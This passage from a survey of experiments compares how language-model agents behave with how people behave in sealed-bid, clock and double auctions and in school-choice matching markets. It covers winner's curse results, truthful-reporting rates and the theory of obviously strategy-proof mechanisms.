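| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 30.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| First-price, independent values | 24.8% | 0.1% | 27.1% | 27.6% | 24.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 14.8% | 30.9% | 40.6% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 10.7% | 9.6% | 53.1% |
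| Closed clock, related values | 5.8% | – | 1.3% | 0.5% | – | – |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 54.9% |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5% | – | – | 0.8% | 5.7% | – |

A dash means fewer than ten usable bids. GPT-5-mini has no usable bids in the clock auctions because it output the dominant strategy immediately and never completed the step-by-step procedure.

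Shah and colleagues compared the models with people on magnitude, direction and ordering. On magnitude, no model fell within the human range in more than two of the five private-value settings. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to people in the first-price auction, but its deviation in the corresponding second-price auction was almost twice as large as theirs.

The models also often erred in the opposite direction from people. In a 1993 second-price experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, 67% of people's bids were above their values and only 6% were below. Of GPT-4o's bids that missed its value by more than 2%, 81% were too low. Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash also mostly underbid, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly overbid. A designer who relied on GPT-4o would expect prices below the truthful level, but human bidders tend to push them above it. In first-price auctions, both people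 and the three large models without extended reasoning mostly bid more than the equilibrium amount.

The researchers tested whether the auction formats that people find harder are also harder for models. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of formats ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. GPT-4o matched the human order on eight of the ten pairs formed by five private-value formats, so its correlation was (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. This correlation stayed positive in all 2,000 recalculations that resampled the model's bids and varied the reconstructed human results. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored 0.67 on the four formats with enough data. Llama 3 8B scored −1 on three formats, a complete reversal of the human order. GPT-5-mini scored −0.33, but its errors were too small for their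 order to mean much.

This success is less impressive than it looks, because a bidder can reproduce part of the human ordering without responding to the payment rule. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o bid on average 82% of its value in first-price auctions and 88% in both second-price and third-price auctions. In third-price auctions, it should have bid above its value. A bidder that always bids 85% of its value deviates from the benchmark by 27.5% in a three-bidder first-price auction but only 15% in a second-price auction. When Shah and colleagues turned down the randomness of GPT-4o's output, its deviations were 28.1% and 14.8%.

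The human subjects in the first-price data also bid close to their full values. They were in groups of five, where the equilibrium bid is 80% of the bidder's value, so bidding the full value is 25% above equilibrium. With three bidders, it would be 50% above. People and GPT-4o therefore have similar first-price deviations even though GPT-4o reduced its bids by roughly 15% and the people barely reduced theirs.

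Truthful play is the benchmark for both clocks and sealed bids, so comparing them doesn't have this problem. GPT-4o's deviation from it fell from 10.7% with sealed bids to less than 1% with either clock, where it only had to decide whether to stay or leave at each price. People improved less.

Shah and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in a simplified version of eBay. Each of three bidders gave the site a maximum bid, and the site raised the bidder's offer only as far as needed to stay ahead. With a fixed closing time, the winner placed the decisive bid in the last of ten periods in 19 of 30 auctions. When a late change of leader would extend the auction, the winner did so in 2 of 30. Field studies found a similar difference between eBay, which had a fixed closing time, and early Amazon auctions, which extended theirs. An extension removes the advantage of bidding at the last minute because it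 gives rivals time to respond.

Some models do not reproduce the effect that a rule change has on people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports a replication of a human experiment on how feedback affects first-price bids. Llama 70B and two Qwen models supported the original conclusion, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini did not. Shah and colleagues therefore advise designers to check models against known human results first, then use several models to screen new designs before testing the best ones on people. This is more cautious than their earlier paper, *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which reported that models agreed with the experimental literature and bid like risk-averse people.

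### When nobody knows what the item is worth

The second-price guarantee assumes that bidders know their own values. Suppose a container of scrap metal is worth 50 to any buyer, and three dealers estimate its value at 40, 50 and 60. If each bids 5 less than its estimate, the dealer with the highest estimate wins a first-price auction at 55 and loses 5. This is called the winner's curse, because the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated most. To avoid it, dealers have to consider what the container would be worth if their own estimate were the highest. With the same bids in a second-price auction, the winner would pay 45 and gain 5.

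In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, all five models deviated more in first-price than in second-price common-value auctions, as people do. GPT-5-mini was almost perfect in private-value auctions, where its prompt contained the value. In common-value auctions, where it had to infer what winning implied about the value, it deviated by 30.2% with first-price rules and 14.8% with second-price rules.

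More bidders make the problem worse, because the highest of seven estimates is usually further from the truth than the highest of four. Shah and colleagues measured the average profit of the winner when GPT-4o bid for items worth between 20 and 29:

| Bidders | Winner's profit, first-price | Winner's profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 1.30 |
| 5 | −4.40 | 0.07 |
| 6 | −5.46 | −2.82 |
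| 7 | −5.55 | −2.83 |

With seven bidders, none of the first-price winners made a profit. People show the same pattern. In a 1986 experiment by Kagel and Levin, winners lost an average of $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven.

The auctions described so far matched copies of one model. In *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, ChatGPT and DeepSeek competed in common-value auctions against simulated human bidders and bidders that followed the equilibrium strategy. Both models lowered their bids somewhat to allow for the winner's curse. At high valuations they still bid too much and suffered from the curse, although seeing the results of earlier auctions helped. At low valuations they did not allow enough for the chance that their estimate was too low.

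The experiments also showed that the equilibrium bid may no longer be the best reply to a model, especially one that bids aggressively. If a dealer outbids a rival that bids more than its own estimate, the dealer's estimate must have been far above the rival's, which makes it more likely that the dealer overestimated the item's value. The equilibrium bid doesn't allow for this because it is calculated for a rival that also follows the equilibrium strategy.

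Real people may not make the adjustment either. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran Colonel Blotto tournaments with more than 200 people and a set of popular language models. In this game, each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states and wins a state by sending more trips there than the opponent. People took all of the top ten places, even when there were as many model strategies as human ones. They hardly changed their strategies when models joined. If people behave the same way in auctions, which the study did not test, they will keep bidding as they would against other people, even where that loses them money. The common-value experiments cannot settle this, because they used simulated people whose behaviour depends on how the researchers built them.

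### The same rule with different models

A mechanism can produce the right outcome even when its participants do not bid truthfully. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports an experiment in which three agents took part in a second-price auction, and the highest value any agent placed on the item was 90. With Llama 4 Scout, the agent with that value bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did so in only one of 30, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. This agent won every trial with both models.

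The outcomes were efficient because the bids in the experiment were far enough apart that errors did not change who won. If the next-highest bid is 65, a bid of 75 still wins, but it would lose to a rival's bid of 85. A principal who checked only the winner would miss the difference between the two models and what they might lose by replacing one with the other.

In the first run, Llama 4 Scout appeared less truthful. The program that extracted bids took the first number in each response, but the model often numbered its reasoning steps before giving its bid, so the program could record a step number as the bid. After the researchers changed the program to take the last number and repeated the experiment, every bid was 90. Even so, 30 correct bids at a single value are weak evidence about how the model bids at other values.

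Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, studied where small models go wrong. They gave six open reasoning models a value and a list of five or seven possible bids, each with its estimated chance of winning. The winner pays its own bid, so the best choice is the one with the highest expected profit, which is the chance of winning times the value minus the bid. Suppose the value is 100:

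| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 20 |
| 60 | 60% | 24 |
| 70 | 70% | 21 |
| 80 | 75% | 15 |

The best bid is 60. A model does not need to predict its rivals, because the table already contains the chances of winning.

Five of the six models rarely made arithmetic errors that mattered. More often, they worked out the expected profit of the best bid, correctly ranked it first, and then chose another. Their wrong choices tended to be the highest bid, wherever it appeared on the list. When the researchers fixed the length of the reasoning at 768 tokens (words or pieces of words), wrong answers cost 7–17% of the profit that an exact calculation would have earned with eBay data.

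Much of the loss came from how the researchers ran the models. Khaleti and colleagues scored each model on a scale where answering without reasoning is 0% and calculating exactly is 100%. Five of the models scored 91–100% when they could decide when to stop within a limit of 4,096 tokens. With 768 tokens, Phi-4-mini scored only 42% when the researchers asked for its answer while its reasoning section was still open, but 84% when they closed the section first. The researchers also used an automatic check that compared each bid with the profits the model had written down and replaced inconsistent bids with the calculated best one. This raised the range of scores across the six models from 42–85% to 84–100%.

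Newer and larger models make far fewer errors than older and smaller ones in simple auctions where the rules are familiar and the prompt contains the bidder's value. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in second-price auctions with values up to $49. Under the standard description of the rules, the models' bids differed from their values by an average of only 3 cents. Most of the 25 models in Dube's first-price experiment also chose the best possible bid.

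### Markets with buyers and sellers

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both make offers, and they trade when one side accepts the other's price. Stock exchanges work this way. A double auction is not strategy-proof, because a buyer who would pay $3 may do better by offering $2. Economists trust it largely because it works well with human traders. Smith showed in 1962 that prices in laboratory markets move towards the competitive equilibrium, the price at which buyers want to buy as much as sellers want to sell, even though no trader knows that price in advance.

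In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated Smith's experiment with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave 11 buyers values from $0.75 to $3.25, in 25-cent steps, and 11 sellers costs over the same range. Each could trade one unit per round. At a price of $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers willing to sell. If they all trade, their combined gain is $7.50, the largest possible.

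The researchers ran ten five-round markets with each model. They measured price dispersion (the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00) and efficiency (the share of the possible gain that traders obtained).

| Traders | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 | Trades, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | – | – | 6 |
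| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 79% | 91% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 83% | 72% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 47% | 67% | 3.5 |

By the last round, people's prices were typically about 7 cents from equilibrium, compared with 23 cents for GPT-5.4 mini and 56 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the models, only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily, as people typically do. GPT-5.4's market was the least efficient, obtaining 36% of the possible gain in the fourth round. Struski and colleagues conclude that the models' markets were less efficient than human ones. This is plausible, but they give no efficiency figure for Smith's subjects, so the comparison is based on prices and the number of trades.

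Trades stalled because most agents improved on the best offer by only one cent at a time. Suppose the best bid is $1.50 and the lowest asking price is $2.50. A buyer who values the item at $3.00 could accept $2.50 and gain 50 cents. If everyone instead improves their offers by a cent, closing the gap takes about 100 improvements, and a round allowed at most 300 turns among 22 traders. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited to accept an offer until the gap had almost closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents typically accepted when the gap was still about 50 cents, so they traded more often.

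GPT-5.4 also revealed private information. After one side of the market made the first offer, the other side's first offer was almost always exactly the trader's own limit. A buyer willing to pay at most $2.75 would open at $2.75, which left it no profit at that price. It could have started lower and raised its offer later.

Some of the stalling may come from the experiment's instructions. The prompt instructed buyers to buy at the lowest possible price and sellers to sell at the highest, and it mentioned a cap on orders without giving its size. With more turns, GPT-5.4 might have completed more trades. Struski and colleagues reply that speed matters too, because traders lose potential gains before the market price settles.

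*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024), an earlier replication, found no convergence to equilibrium. Jia and Yuan recorded the prices that agents posted and matched buyers with sellers whenever their prices crossed. Struski and colleagues found partial convergence using a design closer to a real exchange, in which the best offers stayed open and only new offers that improved on them were accepted.

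Models do better than people in some markets. Thomas Henning and colleagues presented an asset-trading experiment at the American Economic Association's *Large Language Models in Experimental Economics* (2026) session. Human traders are well known for producing price bubbles and crashes in this design, but models mostly kept prices near the asset's true value. One likely reason the models did well is that the true value was known, while traders in a double auction have to discover the equilibrium price through their offers. The absence of bubbles might be welcome in a market run by models, but it makes models poor substitutes for people in studies of bubbles.

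### Reasons for caution

Second-price auctions appear in many textbooks, so a model may repeat a standard answer without working it out. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites the economist John Horton's view that models have probably absorbed the results of many experiments but can still generalise to new situations. The auction results give this view some support. If GPT-4o had copied published human behaviour, it would have overbid in second-price auctions, but it mostly underbid. Smith's double auction is also a textbook experiment, and none of the three models reproduced its result in full. The eBay result is more open to doubt, because last-minute bidding on eBay is well known and a model that recognised the format could have imitated it.

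Memory is a greater worry when a familiar rule is described in unfamiliar words. Zhu and colleagues reworded the second-price rule, without changing it, to say that the other bids set a "price to win". Claude Sonnet 5 bid exactly truthfully with the original wording, but its bids had an average error of $8.70 with the new one. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction instead of a second-price one. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini continued to bid truthfully. If an auction house describes its rules in its own words, a principal therefore can't rely on a test that used the textbook description.

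A large number of trials can also give a false sense of precision. In Zhu and colleagues' sealed-bid experiments, about 40% of the models' written plans were exact copies of another plan by the same model for the same value and prompt, and each copy led to the same bid as the original. Asking a model the same question 100 times may therefore provide little more evidence than asking it once. The main conclusions held when Zhu and colleagues removed the copies, but the original margins of error were too narrow. Using more varied values would test a model better than adding repetitions.

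Models don't necessarily learn from repetition either. Shah and colleagues ran 15 auctions in a row and showed GPT-4o the results of the earlier ones. Its average deviation in first-price auctions was 25.2% in both the first five and the last five. Human subjects often have practice rounds, and some of the human figures in the benchmark leave out the early rounds, so the human results are not quite comparable with a model's single attempt.

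Errors in recording responses can be as large as the effects researchers want to measure. Besides the bidding error described above, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports an initial success rate of 70% for Llama 3.1 8B in free-form negotiations, which rose to 90% in a new run with a corrected program. Two of the three remaining failures had in fact ended in agreement, but the agents had not written their acceptance in the format the program expected. Zhu and colleagues found that an earlier version of their software had matched clock bids with the wrong bidders, which exaggerated the newer models' errors about tenfold.

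As newer models get closer to optimal play in simple auctions, they become better agents and worse substitutes for human subjects. A designer who uses models in place of human subjects might therefore deliberately keep using an older one. A principal has to test the version that will bid, in the kind of market where it will bid. A more capable model is not always the safer choice. In the double auctions, GPT-5.4 mini obtained more of the possible gain than GPT-5.4 in every round, although Struski and colleagues compared too few models to tell whether size was the reason.

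## How language models report preferences in matching markets

In a matching market, an agent submits a ranking instead of a bid, and the effect of an error is harder to predict. Swapping the last two schools on a list may change nothing, but misplacing the first can make a child lose a place. The effect depends on the rule that turns rankings into places. The rules below differ in stability, strategy-proofness and efficiency. Strategy-proofness here concerns only the students' rankings. Efficiency also ignores the schools' preferences, and means that no student could get a better place without another getting a worse one.

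### Four rules applied to one market

Suppose schools a, b and c have one seat each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1's ranking | a | b | c |
| Student 2's ranking | a | b | c |
| Student 3's ranking | b | a | c |
| School a's ranking | Student 3 | Student 2 | Student 1 |
| School b's ranking | Student 1 | Student 3 | Student 2 |

School c's ranking makes no difference to the results below.

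The Boston rule, or immediate acceptance, works like deferred acceptance except that every acceptance is final. In the first round, students 1 and 2 apply to school a, which accepts student 2, and student 3 gets the seat at school b. Student 1 then applies to b, but student 3 keeps the seat even though b ranks student 1 higher, so student 1 ends up at school c. Student 1 would have won the seat at b by listing it first, so the Boston rule rewards a false ranking.

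Under deferred acceptance, a truthful student 1 gets b anyway, because b has accepted student 3 only provisionally. Student 3 then applies to a, which drops student 2, and student 2 ends up at c. The outcome is stable but inefficient, since students 1 and 3 would both gain by swapping places. Deferred acceptance rules out the swap because a ranks student 2 above student 1.

Top trading cycles lets students 1 and 3 trade their priorities at schools a and b. In each round, every student points to their favourite remaining school, and every school points to the remaining student it ranks highest. This always creates at least one closed loop. Here student 3 points to b, b to student 1, student 1 to a, and a to student 3. Students in a loop get the school they point to and leave, and the others start a new round. Students 1 and 3 both get their first choice, but student 2 can object that a ranks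 student 1 below student 2. According to *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), no other efficient and strategy-proof rule can avoid some of these objections without creating new ones, at least when each school has one seat.

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) reaches the same outcome differently. It runs deferred acceptance, then identifies students who kept someone else out of a school but later lost the seat themselves. Student 2 did this by holding the seat at school a long enough for student 1 to be turned away. The procedure deletes a from student 2's list and runs deferred acceptance again. Student 2 gets c both times, so the deletion doesn't harm student 2, and the other two students get their first choices.

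| Rule | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Stable here | Efficient here | Strategy-proof in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | b | c | a | Yes | No | Yes |
| Top trading cycles | a | c | b | No | Yes | Yes |
| EADA | a | c | b | No | Yes | No |
| Boston | c | a | b | No | Yes | No |

A profitable lie under EADA is much harder to find than one under the Boston rule. One of the markets in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, an experiment by Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, contains such a lie. With names added, it works like this:

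1. Priya ranks five companies in the order 5, 1, 2, 4, 3. If everyone is honest, Omar beats Eve to Company 4, Eve then takes Company 5 from Priya, and Priya ends up at Company 2, her third choice.
2. Suppose Priya moves Company 4 up to second place. After losing Company 5 to Eve, she applies to Company 4, which ranks her first and drops Omar.
3. Omar has now kept Eve out of a company that he then lost, so the procedure deletes Company 4 from his list and starts again.
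4. Eve gets Company 4, her own first choice, and never applies to Company 5. Priya keeps Company 5, her first choice.

Priya has to foresee the whole chain. If the second run had not helped her, she would have been stuck at Company 4, her fourth choice.

The main argument for the Boston rule is efficiency, but this advantage may be small in large markets. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance* (2026) examines how far down their lists students are placed on average. It finds that this average grows with the number of students at the same rate under the Boston rule and deferred acceptance, while the best attainable average stays constant. The comparison leaves out strategic lying, which could make the Boston rule's results worse.

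### Agents in five-by-five markets

Hoshino and colleagues tested all four rules with language model agents. Each market had five applicants and five organisations with one place each. The applicants' agents were all copies of either GPT-5.2, with reasoning set to "none", or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers presented the markets as job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. They used five sets of preferences and ran each combination 100 times.

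Every agent saw everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find and the experiment a demanding test of honest reporting. The prompts described each procedure without naming it or stating that honesty was the best strategy.

The experiment also included random serial dictatorship, in which applicants take turns in random order and each receives their favourite remaining place. This rule is strategy-proof, and efficient once the order is known, but it ignores the organisations' priorities. Two further markets had no central rule, and agents on both sides negotiated by message for up to 30 rounds. A program paired the agents at random in the passive version, while applicants chose whom to contact in the active version. The design has 21,000 trials across all seven kinds of market.

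Deferred acceptance produced stable outcomes in at least 86% of trials in every setting. Passive negotiation did so in at most 60%. Active negotiation was usually below 70%, but it reached 99–100% in three settings. The results for efficiency were similar, with at least 99% for random serial dictatorship and at most 46% for passive negotiation. One likely reason negotiation did worse is that acceptances were final, so a company that took an early applicant could not switch to a better one.

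Central rules were not always as efficient as theory predicts for honest applicants. Top trading cycles was mostly 80–100% efficient but fell below 50% in some job markets. In two of the preference sets, deferred acceptance, EADA and top trading cycles would all have been efficient with honest lists, and deferred acceptance did best because its agents lied least. The other two outperformed it in the preference sets where it is inefficient even with honest lists.

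Hoshino and colleagues counted a list as truthful only if it matched the applicant's true ranking exactly.

| Rule | Truthful lists, agents | Truthful lists, people |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | About 55% |
| EADA | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 87–96% in one experiment |
| Boston | Lowest of the five | – |

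The figures for deferred acceptance and EADA are averages over the two preference sets in which EADA can be manipulated. The human figures for these two rules come from a 2024 experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, which used the same preferences. The other human figures come from experiments with different instructions, so they are only a rough guide.

People's honesty varies widely with the design of the experiment. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, list earlier experiments on deferred acceptance in which from 16% to over 90% of people told the truth. In their own experiment, parents ranked seven schools once, knowing only part of what others wanted. Just 26% were truthful under deferred acceptance and 29% under EADA, not a significant difference. The agents' 95% is therefore high by most human standards. But Hoshino and colleagues rely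 on one human experiment for their contrast between people, who were more honest under EADA, and models, which were more honest under deferred acceptance.

Agents that misreported their preferences under the Boston rule tended to get a place they liked better. Under EADA, misreporting seldom helped, and many agents ended up worse off. The models could apparently spot a simple opportunity like student 1's, but could not reliably spot a chain like Priya's.

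### Why a strategy-proof rule can draw more lies

Agents were more truthful under deferred acceptance than under top trading cycles in almost every comparison. GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful under top trading cycles than under EADA, as theory would suggest, since some applicants can gain by misreporting under EADA but none can under top trading cycles. Gemini, however, was more truthful under EADA.

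The prospect of real gains cannot explain this, because no applicant can gain by lying under top trading cycles. It does not explain much of the lying under EADA either. In three of the five preference sets, no applicant could gain by lying under EADA, yet agents still lied significantly more than under deferred acceptance in nearly every comparison.

Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents may not have fully understood the more complex procedures. The near-perfect honesty under random serial dictatorship, the simplest of the five, supports this, as do the results for GPT-5.2. That model was significantly less truthful under top trading cycles than under deferred acceptance in every preference set except the first, where all the organisations rank applicants in the same order and top trading cycles therefore amounts to applicants choosing in that order. Gemini, however, was less truthful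 under top trading cycles even in that set.

Older models had trouble carrying out matching procedures. Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, asked seven of them to compute stable matchings. Models without reasoning training failed even with ten participants on each side. With 50 on each side and random preferences, only Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, in 8% of cases. The models could identify deferred acceptance and its steps, but made small errors that accumulated as they carried them out.

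However, an agent can submit an honest list without carrying out the procedure. Alder could bid its value in the second-price auction without predicting its rivals' bids, and an applicant can likewise copy out its true ranking. Complexity does harm only if the agent tries to predict the outcome and adjusts its list accordingly.

Zhu and colleagues tested this for deferred acceptance by prompting models to think strategically. They used four students, four schools and four older models, and measured the share of school pairs that each list put in the wrong order.

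| Added prompt | Average error | Error of Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Plan for one rejection | 7.8% | 12.7% |
| Plan for two rejections | 5.1% | – |
| Consider what others will do | 5.1% | – |
| Consider what others expect you to do | 9.1% | 14.3% |

Four schools form six pairs, so an error of 4.2% means an average of about 0.25 wrong pairs per list. At least three-quarters of the lists without an added prompt must therefore have been completely truthful.

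Thinking about strategy can make an agent lie when honesty is optimal, but the effect was uneven. Planning prompts hardly affected Claude 3.5 Haiku or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and prompts about other participants slightly improved Gemini's lists. Planning for two rejections also did less harm than planning for one, so more strategic thinking does not always produce more errors. Similarly, Freer and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a reasoning test were less truthful under all the rules. Under EADA, these people also tended to get worse places, although the evidence for this was weaker.

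The prompt can also change an agent's honesty without changing its incentives. In the experiment by Hoshino and colleagues, truth-telling was about 4 percentage points lower in job markets than in the two school settings, and efficiency was about 7 points lower. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.2. In the deferred acceptance experiment by Zhu and colleagues, an instruction to be risk-averse raised the average error to about 19%, although honest ranking is best whatever one's attitude to risk. A parent who tells an agent to play it safe could end up with a worse school as a result. (Explaining why honest ranking is safe had the opposite effect.)

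The example prompt that Hoshino and colleagues published for deferred acceptance includes the deletion stage that belongs to EADA. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, because agents' honesty should not have differed so consistently between the two rules if they had received the same text for both. But it means readers cannot check exactly what the deferred acceptance agents saw.

The most plausible explanation is that some agents try to manipulate a procedure they do not understand, and that how often they try depends on the model and the prompt. But Zhu and colleagues did not test top trading cycles, and Hoshino and colleagues could not separate misunderstanding from excessive strategic thinking. A next step would be to run GPT-5.2 on the same markets with reasoning turned on. If misunderstanding is the main cause, most of the misreports under top trading cycles should disappear.

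### Larger markets, shorter lists and uncertain preferences

A prompt can easily hold the preferences of ten participants. In a city with thousands of applicants, an agent would know much less about the others, so it might lie less often because the effect of a lie would be harder to predict. Longer lists also give an agent more chances to make mistakes. If it had a 1% chance of misplacing each entry, independently of the others, it would get a list of five right 95% of the time but a list of 50 only 61% of the time. The agents' truth-telling rates therefore may not apply to larger markets, or to schools with many seats.

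Some systems let students list only a few schools, and deferred acceptance then no longer guarantees that ranking schools truthfully is a student's best strategy. Suppose each student in the earlier example could name only one school. Student 1 would get no seat by naming a, the true favourite, but would get one by naming b. A student who can rank five of 20 schools has 1,860,480 possible five-school lists.

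*The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (2026) simulates such a market with two tiers of schools. Students who want only the top tier fill their lists with top-tier schools. More flexible students must decide how many top-tier schools to list, and the best number depends on what others do. An agent that always lists its principal's favourites would do badly here. To do well, it would need the kind of strategic reasoning that causes needless errors when lists are unrestricted. The agents' success under the Boston rule suggests that models can sometimes reason this way, but those agents knew everyone's preferences.

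In all these experiments with agents, the researchers also gave each agent its principal's preferences. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) instead simulates a Chinese marriage market in which agents form a view of a potential partner only when they meet. It reports a better balance of welfare and stability than standard procedures achieve. But its agents represent simulated people, so the study cannot show whether an agent would understand a real principal.

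Misunderstanding the principal may be a bigger problem than misplaced strategy. The course-allocation agent tested by Soumalias and colleagues got about 28% of comparisons wrong when it had to infer a student's preferences from a description. The models in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues misordered only 4.2% of pairs when they knew the values. These rates are not exactly comparable, because judging sets of courses is harder than sorting four numbers. Strategy-proofness does not protect against misunderstanding. If student 1's agent wrongly believed that its principal preferred c to b, it would list a, c, b in good faith, and deferred acceptance would send student 1 to c instead of b.

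## Obvious strategy-proofness and the wording of rules

If agents misreport because they misunderstand a procedure, its designer can choose an easier one or explain the existing one better. Economists first looked for easier procedures because people make mistakes too. In theory, an ascending clock auction is equivalent to a second-price auction, since choosing a price at which to leave amounts to choosing a bid. But the two produced very different results in a 1987 experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin, which Li (2024) describes in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*. The final price equalled the second-highest value, as theory predicts, in 76% of clock auctions but in at most 20% of second-price auctions, and thirty rounds of practice did not eliminate the difference.

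### The worst case and the best case

Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) explains the difference by the comparisons a bidder has to make. Let T be truthful play and D any other strategy, and take the first point at which they call for different choices. Let s be whatever the other participants might do, given that play has reached this point. In a strategy-proof mechanism,

u(T, s) ≥ u(D, s) for every s,

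where u is the participant's payoff. In an obviously strategy-proof mechanism,

u(T, s) ≥ u(D, s′) for every s and every s′.

The prime makes the condition much stricter, because the others may behave differently after truthful play than after the departure. The worst result of staying truthful must be at least as good as the best result of departing.

The table illustrates this with Alder, which values the printing press at 100. It compares a sealed bid of 100 with one of 115. For a clock auction in which the price has reached 85, it compares staying until 100 with leaving at once.

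| Highest rival bid or leaving price | Sealed bid of 100 | Sealed bid of 115 | Clock at 85, stay until 100 | Clock at 85, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | – | – |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst result | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Best result | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

A dash means that Alder has already won. As shown earlier, bidding 100 is never worse than bidding 115, but Alder has to go through the rows to see this, because the worst result of bidding 100 is 0 and the best result of bidding 115 is 20. On the clock, Alder never has to work out what its rivals might do. Until the price passes 100, the worst result of staying is 0 and so is the best result of leaving. After that, leaving gives 0 and staying gives either 0 or a loss.

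Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a participant with a certain limit on its reasoning can recognise it as dominant. This participant knows which results each choice could lead to, but cannot work out that if one bid would win at 80, another would too. Second-price and third-price auctions look the same to such a bidder, because in both it either wins and pays no more than its bid, or loses and pays nothing. Since bidding above value makes sense in a third-price auction, the bidder cannot tell that truthful bidding is best in a second-price one.

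Obvious strategy-proofness also reduces the need to trust the organiser. Li showed that these mechanisms still work when the only promises the organiser can make to each participant are ones that participant could catch it breaking. Vickrey's shill reads Alder's sealed bid and then bids just below it. The shill cannot do this in a clock auction, because Alder does not write down its limit.

### When deferred acceptance can be made obvious

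In most school systems, deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, proved that no such version exists for some school priorities, and that one almost certainly doesn't exist when priorities are random and the market is large. The difficulty arises because an applicant who holds a seat at a school can still lose it to someone the school ranks higher.

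They also found that an obviously strategy-proof version exists if the schools' priorities contain no cycles. A cycle occurs when one school ranks three applicants in the order a, b, c and another school ranks c above a. Acyclic priorities allow very little disagreement, because the applicants must fall into groups of one or two, and every school must rank the groups in the same order. Schools can differ only about the order within a pair.

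Suppose that schools w, x, y and z all rank Students A and B above C and D. Schools w and y put A first, and x and z put B first. The procedure then works like this:

1. A says whether w is its favourite school. If so, A gets w. If not, A answers the same question about y.
2. If A wants neither, B answers the same questions about x and z.
3. If either student takes a school, the other picks from the rest. If both decline, A's favourite is x or z and B's is w or y, so both get their favourites.
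4. C and D divide the two remaining schools in the same way.

If w is A's favourite, saying yes gives A the best possible result. If it is not, A can safely say no because w will still be available to A after B has taken x or z.

Thomas (2020), in *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof*, proved that deferred acceptance can also be obviously strategy-proof under some cyclical priorities, but only if all schools except two rank the applicants involved identically and those two differ by swapping adjacent applicants in a particular pattern. In the previous section's three-student market, school a ranks the students 3, 2, 1 and school b ranks them 1, 3, 2, so the market would qualify only if school c ranked them 3, 1, 2.

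### Sealed bids and clocks with four models

Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds of procedure on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Each auction had three bidders with independent values between $0 and $49. In the clock auction, the price rose in 50-cent steps, and bidders did not learn when others dropped out.

| Model | Average deviation from value, sealed bid | Average deviation from value, clock |
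|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models played closer to truthfully on average in the clock auction, and most of the errors of $10 or more disappeared. Only the losers' exits are fully informative, because the auction ends before the winner has to leave. On average, the losers left within $0.33 to $1.16 of their values, depending on the model.

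The models' errors with sealed bids can be traced to their written plans, which most often were to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. GPT-4o stated this intention in 66% of its plans for first-price auctions, 68% for second-price and 60% for third-price, so it seems to have applied the same habit regardless of the payment rule.

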